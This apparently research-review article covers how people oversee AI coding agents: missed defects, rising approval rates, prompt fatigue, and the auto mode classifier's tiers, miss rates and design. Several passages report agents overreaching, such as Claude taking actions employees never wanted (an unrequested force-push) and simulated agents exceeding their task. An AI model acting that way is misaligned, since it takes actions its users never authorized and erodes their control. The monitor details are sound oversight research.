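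One participant said of the test cases and the required checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." The researchers had warned everyone at the start that the checks were incomplete, but this general caution was not enough. Another participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried mixing them, and found the defect. The researchers suggest that tools should make clear what a passing check establishes and highlight the requirements it leaves untested, though they did not test this idea. For the billing function, a tool could display "No test includes a refund."

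Passing tests are an incomplete guide in real projects too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives agents real problems from open-source projects and checks their solutions with automated tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers can reject code that works, so the rejection rate does not measure how many solutions had hidden defects. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback.

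An agent can write more checks, but someone has to judge whether they are right. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers could do this. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that should hold, for example that a fully refunded bill comes to zero. The programmers recognized 74% of correct assertions as correct but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect. They were similarly confident when judging either kind, and explanations in ordinary language gave no overall benefit.

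### Confidence, time and skill

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants' confidence was an equally poor guide. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had repaired the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not, so both groups would have answered an "Are you sure?" dialog in much the same way.

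People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for the ones they missed. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. However, participants gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make a person feel thorough.

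Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates the difference in checking. Spending longer also didn't guarantee that participants caught the defect. One function combined overlapping classes in the same room, and the agent had written `<=` where it needed `<`, so the function merged a class ending at ten with one starting at ten. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on this task, and one of the twelve caught the defect. Nine of twelve caught the defect in the billing function, in an average of 6.1 minutes. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

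Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents had no measurable link to success. Perhaps frequent use of agents teaches people to give instructions and accept results, but not where refund calculations tend to go wrong.

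### What gaze did not reveal

Participants wore glasses that recorded their eye movements. Their eyes came to rest on a spot (a fixation) about 147 times a minute when they repaired a defect and 167 times when they missed it. Among the sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other, the difference was reversed, with about seven more fixations a minute in the task they got right. The overall gap may therefore reflect differences between people who tended to catch defects and people who didn't, rather than slower, more careful reading when a defect was caught.

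These measures describe how often and how far the eyes moved, but not which line they rested on. Barik and colleagues learned more from their students' gaze because they recorded where on the screen each fixation fell. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones either.

Pauses in typing were more useful. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they repaired the defect, and 43% in tasks where they missed it. Somebody who is reading the requirements or thinking about a refund doesn't need to type, so a tool that treated an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention would tend to interrupt the people who were checking properly.

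### How long attention lasts after a failure

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed twelve regular AI users. One had become more careful after the AI cited an article that did not exist, which the user said "snapped me out of it." The experiment gave some indication of how long this caution lasts, because the silent defect appeared at different points in the round.

| When the silent defect came | Repaired |
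|---|---|
| Before the visible failure in that round | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Directly after the visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After the visible failure and then a correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

A failure may make people alert, and one success may undo the effect, but the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. The eleven tasks in the last row came from only six people, and the test that took this into account gave *p* = 0.046, barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. The contrast remained after adjusting for this, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both of the groups that came after a failure.

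If attention rose after a failure and then wore off, detection should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Perhaps a success after a repaired failure makes people more trusting than they were at first. The low figure may also be partly due to harder tasks or to six people who were not very good at finding defects. The rise from 39% to 50% is small enough to be chance. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper's overall rate of 40% after a visible failure implies 14 repairs, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing repair belonged to the smaller group, that group's rate would double.

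Learning what they had missed may have changed participants' behaviour for longer. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their three solutions had done. Participants then repaired 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They made additional checks about as often as before, but more often recognized a defect when they saw evidence of it. One person who had failed a task that seemed to go well said it "made me think there might be a trap." Confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Practice could explain some of the improvement in repairs.

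The agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks. Developers who see mostly correct code have less reason to look for defects, and they rarely learn so soon which ones they missed.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used public GitHub records to look for changes in reviewers over months, which a study of six tasks can't show. On GitHub, a developer or an agent proposes a change in a pull request, and others review it before it becomes part of the project. The researchers studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, with 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months in 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

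| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews, more than half in both columns, only commented. A 42.4% approval rate therefore doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the rest.

Yu and colleagues found that approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for the rest. The increase was clear only for GitHub's Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the intervals for the change included zero.

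The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This is mostly waiting time, and a reviewer who responds after 13 hours may have spent ten seconds or an hour on the code.

### Habituation, justified trust or too much work

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload. They note that these reviewers commented less, and argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but still inspect the code as closely as before.

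This argument has two weaknesses. A person with good reason to trust an agent may sensibly check its work less. Also, approvals usually need no comment, so a rise in approvals would itself lower the average number of comments. Suppose approvals never came with comments on the code, while all other reviews averaged 1.40. As approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, the overall average would fall from 1.01 comments to 0.81, close to the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues found, even if nobody read less carefully. Some approvals do come with comments, so this probably explains only part of the fall.

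The number of comments is also a weak measure of scrutiny because some comments direct an AI tool. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, sorted human comments on agents' pull requests from the same dataset. About 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, so a reviewer could write fewer comments because the agent needed less steering. The category for ordinary human review included remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

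Even if reviewers did become less careful, the change may be closer to automation complacency than to habituation. Each pull request contains different code, so reviewers mainly become familiar with the agent.

#### Did the agents deserve more trust?

Nobody measured the quality of the code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were updated during 2025, and that approving more of their work would be rational if that work had improved. Reviewers may also have learned to give the agents better instructions or more suitable tasks, and so received better code.

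There is some evidence against this explanation. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so later ones were probably not much easier to review. In statistical models for individual reviewers, the number of earlier reviews predicted approval better than the date did, which would be surprising if new versions of the agents had caused the rise. But reviewers gain experience over time, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate, and instructions would also improve with experience.

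In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human-written ones from the same projects. Approval of agents' code had risen to 41.7% by July, while approval of human code had fallen to 29.1% by June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code. But habituation to agents and justified trust in them would both raise approval of agents' code alone, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the rise. It also doesn't explain why approval of human code fell. Perhaps developers gave agents the easier changes and kept the difficult ones.

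#### What happens when there is more to review

The longer waiting time fits the third explanation, workload. The best evidence for that explanation comes from a company whose technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

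Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments each month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Reviewers with a fixed amount of time for careful reading would produce this pattern even without habituation.

The lighter review did no obvious harm. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, and shortly after merging AI-written code, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss some defects and problems that make code harder to maintain. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, so the code that reviewers skipped may have been mostly harmless.

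Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code rose and human review comments per line fell. Other studies suggest that agents' code still gets a good deal of attention from human reviewers. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from humans. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. These studies compare the two kinds of code at a given level of reviewer experience, so they don't contradict a decline in attention as reviewers gain experience.

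Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents. Agent authorship may not be the reason, because in projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the humans'.

Of the three explanations, workload has the most direct support, though from a different group of developers. Habituation and justified trust remain possible for the GitHub reviewers. To tell these two apart, researchers would need to know how many defects each reviewer approved early and late. If reviewers approved more code but let through no more defects, their trust was probably justified.

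### Code suggestions that nobody looks at

Review records also can't show whether a person looked at the code before approving it. Eye tracking can, but most studies so far have looked at an older kind of tool, which suggests code while the developer types. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) found that programmers spent 12–16% less time looking at Copilot's code than at code they wrote with a human partner.

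In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) recorded the gaze of 35 professional and student developers as they programmed with AI code suggestions. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at the others for about 0.9 seconds on average and used fewer than 25% of them, so they used at most about one suggestion in eight overall.

Ignoring a suggestion is usually sensible, because it appears without a request, often when the developer already knows what she wants to type. Alakmeh and colleagues regard even brief looks at suggestions as small interruptions to the developer's work. An agent's diff is usually longer and comes from a task that the user gave the agent, so it doesn't follow that developers ignore half of an agent's diffs.

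If a developer ignores a suggestion, the code normally stays out of her program, but if she doesn't read an agent's diff, the code may already be in the file, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, or one keystroke away, as when Mira approved the sixty-line reset script.

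## Reading everything, reading selectively, and asking the user less often

Mira approved a sixty-line script without reading it. Whether that was a mistake depends on what reading would have cost her and what it could have prevented. Let *p* be the chance that a request is dangerous, *q* the chance that she recognizes and stops the danger if she reads, *L* the harm she would then avoid, and *c* the cost of reading. Reading pays when

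$p \times q \times L > c$.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a short description took about 16 seconds per request and stopped 45% of the unsafe ones. If Mira did as well, and one request in a thousand was dangerous, reading the descriptions would save her time only if the average dangerous request, once approved, would cause more than about ten hours of work. A badly edited file might take her a few minutes to fix, but losing the customers' orders could mean weeks of work.

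A user can therefore be right to skip reading some requests and wrong to skip others, but she has to guess *L* before she reads, often from little more than a script's name. The value of *c* should also account for the harmless requests that a suspicious reader denies.

### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) compares the time ordinary internet users spend following security advice with the time it could save them. He imagines an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes up ten hours of each victim's time. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes each user longer than 0.98 seconds a day to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if the advice works perfectly.

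Herley's real examples give much the same result. If users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. PayPal's total fraud losses were about 13 cents per active user per year, roughly one minute's pay at the US minimum wage. Banks also refunded most victims, so users had even less to gain. Herley concludes that people who ignore such advice are behaving rationally, and that the security community needs educating, rather than the users.

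Someone who clicks through forty harmless prompts could use the same defence. It is a good defence when the harm is modest, as in Herley's case, but the formula gives a different result when harm is rare and severe. Suppose one request in ten thousand would destroy 2,000 hours of work. A reader who catches 45% of dangerous requests should then be willing to spend more than five minutes on every request.

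Users can't judge such rare risks well from experience. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user has a 37% chance of encountering none in 1,000 requests, and she could easily conclude that the risk is zero.

The argument also changes when someone else bears the loss. Herley's phishing totals include the banks' losses, so on his figures the neglect was efficient for society as well as for the user. In an agent tool, neglect that is efficient for the user may not be efficient for society. Mira's customers would lose their orders, and if she weighs only her own time, she will read less than they would want.

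### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People may be less likely to catch a danger when dangers are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Looking for one bad line in a long diff or in two hundred lines of terminal output is a similar task, and a reviewer who rarely finds anything may also stop looking too soon. But a one-line command doesn't require a search. Mira can read all of `npm run db:reset` at a glance, so if she misses the danger, she probably didn't understand the command. The people in the experiment also knew what they were looking for, but a developer reading a diff often doesn't. The exact percentages therefore don't carry over to approval prompts, but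 the result is a reason to distrust catch rates from experiments in which half of the requests were malicious.

Anthropic has reportedly run a more direct test. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about auto mode, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code while researchers secretly replaced one routine request with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than fifty prompts.

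Habituation or fatigue would predict the fall from 17% to 5%. But even at the start, before anyone had time to tire, testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, so repetition can't be the main reason for the misses. The testers worked in isolated environments and may have felt, correctly, that nothing was at stake. They may also have failed to recognize the danger, and the blog post doesn't mention whether anyone asked them. If each tester saw only one planted command, the early and late figures also come from different people, and those who reached fifty prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

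### What auto mode takes off the screen

If people catch so little, a tool could ask them less often and have software do more of the checking. Claude Code's auto mode does this by sorting actions into three tiers, which Anthropic describes as follows.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and whatever the user's saved rules allow | The action runs |
| 2 | Writing or editing files inside the project | The action runs |
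| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, subagents, and changes outside the project | A classifier decides |

Auto mode drops saved approvals broad enough to let the agent run any code, including approvals for a package manager's run commands. If Mira had earlier allowed every command that begins with `npm run`, the database reset would still go to the classifier.

The classifier is a language model that works in two steps. A fast filter, tuned to err on the side of blocking, checks every action in the third tier. If it flags an action, the model reasons about it at greater length before deciding. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on the 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

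| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step removes most false alarms but also lets more dangers through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

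The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the output of its commands. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text in a file can sway the decision. In Mira's session, the classifier would therefore not receive the terminal warning about the missing test database. It would have to infer the danger from the line that loads the default address in the reset script, which it would have because the agent wrote the script in a tool call.

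When the classifier blocks an action, the explanation normally goes to the agent and not to the user, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and if it is running without an interface, it stops instead. A false alarm therefore makes the agent try again without interrupting the user. But a user can also finish a session without learning that her agent tried to do something dangerous. Almost everything she still sees is passive, so whether she notices a problem depends on the trace, the folded output and the closing message.

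Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts. It says the change is arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully, and that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### A thousand actions, five of them dangerous

To see when filtering helps, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. Ana has to approve every one. Ben uses a tool that asks him only about the actions its classifier flags. The classifier has the error rates that Anthropic measured, so it flags 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones.

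On average, Ben gets prompts for 4.15 of the five dangerous actions and about four of the 995 harmless ones. At 16 seconds each, his eight prompts take about two minutes, while Ana's take four and a half hours. Half of Ben's prompts concern a real danger, compared with one in 200 of Ana's.

| Share of dangers caught among those shown | Stopped by Ana | Stopped by Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch 90% | 4.5 | 3.7 |
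| Both catch 45% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Ana catches 14%, Ben 45% | 0.7 | 1.9 |

If Ana and Ben read equally well, Ana stops more dangers, because Ben never sees the ones the classifier misses. He stops more only if 83% of his catch rate is higher than her catch rate. The 14% in the last row is roughly the rate Anthropic's testers reportedly achieved, and the 45% comes from Hossain and colleagues, so the row combines two very different experiments.

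In the real auto mode, Ben would normally see none of the eight prompts, and the classifier would block all 4.15 dangerous actions. Asking him can only lower the number blocked, because he may approve some of them. The benefit of asking is that he can approve the four harmless actions, though the agent may find alternatives to those by itself. Even after a block, the agent keeps working and could still cause the same harm in another way.

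### When users write the rules themselves

The case for Ben assumes that people read requests better when they see fewer, more suspicious ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gives some evidence on this from an August 2026 experiment that simulated a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group of participants approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model let eight harmless actions run and sent participants the other ten, including all seven that overreached.

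The third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act.

| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
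| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

In the second group, seven of every ten prompts concerned an overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the first. The people who saw the filtered prompts did not block a larger share. This is weak evidence against the assumption, because 18 actions are too few to tire anyone, so filtering had little fatigue to relieve. The descriptions in the prompts were also the same in every group, so they did not mark an action as suspicious.

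The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They were 13 seconds faster than those who approved every action, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Rules might save more time over a longer period, since people would write them only once.

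Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. They set 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt and rules allowed the other 15. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without blocking anything useful, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

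It isn't clear why they then approved so much. The gap can't be due to "never" rules removing some actions before participants saw a prompt, because the 39.6% counts every overreaching action. It also doesn't seem to come from the participants the researcher recruited to this group after random assignment ended, since it was slightly larger among those who had joined earlier. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already exercised some control, but the experiment didn't test this.

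Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach, even though they hadn't asked for it. For example, 88% of the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, one of the seven actions. But this doesn't explain all the approvals. In 56 cases, participants with an "ask" rule faced an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24.

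### Choosing the moment to ask

Other researchers have left checking to the user and studied when a tool should ask for it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, people typically stepped through the history from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

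The researchers turned this pattern into a model that places checks so as to minimize the total expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time still to come is

$T[i,j] = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{ij}\,T^*[j] + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{im}\left((m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + T^*[m-1]\right)$

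Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance that every step since *i* is right, $Q_{im}$ is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*, and $T^*[k]$ is the shortest expected time to finish from verified step *k*. The first term is the time the check takes. If every step is right, the user carries on from *j*. If not, she looks through the steps up to *m*, explains the mistake, waits while the agent redoes *m* to *j*, and carries on from the last step she knows to be right. A program calculates $T^*$ from the end of the task backwards and picks the best next check for each starting point.

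In one example, a five-step task has success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every check, diagnosis and redone step takes one unit of time. From step 3, the user's best plan is to wait until the agent finishes step 5 before checking its work. The expected remaining time is about 2.4 units, compared with about 3 if the user also checks after step 4.

Forty-eight people then tried the schedule on simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. With intermediate checks, a task took 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.54%. Thirty-nine of the 48 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. The benefit depended on where the mistake was:

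| Position of the agent's mistake | Change in total time |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

These savings probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use. All the tasks in this comparison seem to have contained a mistake, and when the agent makes none, extra checks only add time. The model also assumed an agent that gets 87.5% to 93% of its steps right, so it would finish only about one task in three without an error. More accurate agents would need fewer checks. The user study compared the model's timing only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that this timing is better than checking every few steps.

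The schedule minimizes time and assumes that a check finds the mistake. In the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also treats every mistake as reversible, which fits a wrong item in a shopping basket but not a deleted database. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In the earlier formula, their model varies *p* from step to step, and the added checks would account for *L*.

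### What experienced users do

People who use agents a lot seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Anthropic published data on this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). According to a summary by Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

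The rise in interruptions could mean that experienced users pay closer attention. They may also interrupt more because they have turned off the prompts that let them reject a bad action, which leaves interrupting as the only way to stop one. Or they may have stronger opinions about how the agent should work. Anthropic's figures don't show how many interruptions stopped anything dangerous.

Part of the shift towards automatic approval may have little to do with trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes, in a passage reprinted by The Greek Courier, that some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from the average new user from the start.

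Interrupting an agent depends more on the display than approving its actions does. An approval prompt waits for an answer, but to interrupt in time, a user has to be looking at the right part of the screen while the agent is still making the mistake.

### Who should do the checking

Anthropic argues for showing users fewer prompts and automatically checking the risky actions that remain. The reported test with planted commands is the best evidence for this, though it comes from a company that sells the classifier. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* agrees and cites Anthropic's figures that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of individual requests. The post takes this as a sign that people are good at judging the overall direction. They may be, but users can also reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure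 how well they detect danger.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for another look, severe unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may well keep manual approval for their riskiest work, so the gap could exist even if both modes prevented harm equally well.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that constant prompts wear people out. They want tools to reserve the user's attention for decisions that need it and then make her think harder about those. A tool could have her write down her own view before it shows the agent's recommendation, or choose between several actions instead of accepting or rejecting one. It could also show the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" Mira might have answered that the command would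 reset a test database, which she could then have checked. Nobody would put up with such questions at forty requests an hour, but they are manageable at one or two.

They object to simply removing the person because oversight is a skill that fades without use. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves people least prepared for the moments when it fails. This concern applies to auto mode, which asks the user to step in after three blocks in a row. By then the agent is stuck on something that looks dangerous, and the user may not have followed its work for an hour.

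Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorize a step in a plan already under way. They also argue that better displays alone won't solve the problem, because no display can cure fatigue after a long session, so employers also need to provide breaks, rotate staff, and give people regular practice at working without AI.

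Their position paper doesn't test these measures on people supervising agents. They concede that users may dislike tools that make them think more. They also propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, but warn that an employer could use records of the results for workplace surveillance.

The third position is that users should not carry so much of the responsibility. Passi and Singh (2026) make this case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society and based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can do, can observe what it is doing, and have real control over it. A pause button, for example, is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Without those conditions, the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame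 for failures that others shaped.

Passi and Singh want companies that build agents to make it easier to trace a result back to the work behind it and to set limits before the agent starts. They want organizations that deploy agents to give overseers time, training and authority, and to ensure access to the records when something goes wrong. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two papers don't agree independently.

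Mira's case partly supports this position. Reading the prompts would take her about 11 minutes per session, while setting up a test database would take half an hour, once. After three sessions, the test database would have taken less time than reading, and it would protect the orders even on days when she read nothing. But she works for a small shop, where the same person may deploy the agent and click "approve". And if she ever asks the agent to repair the live database, it will need access to the orders, and someone will have to read its request for access.
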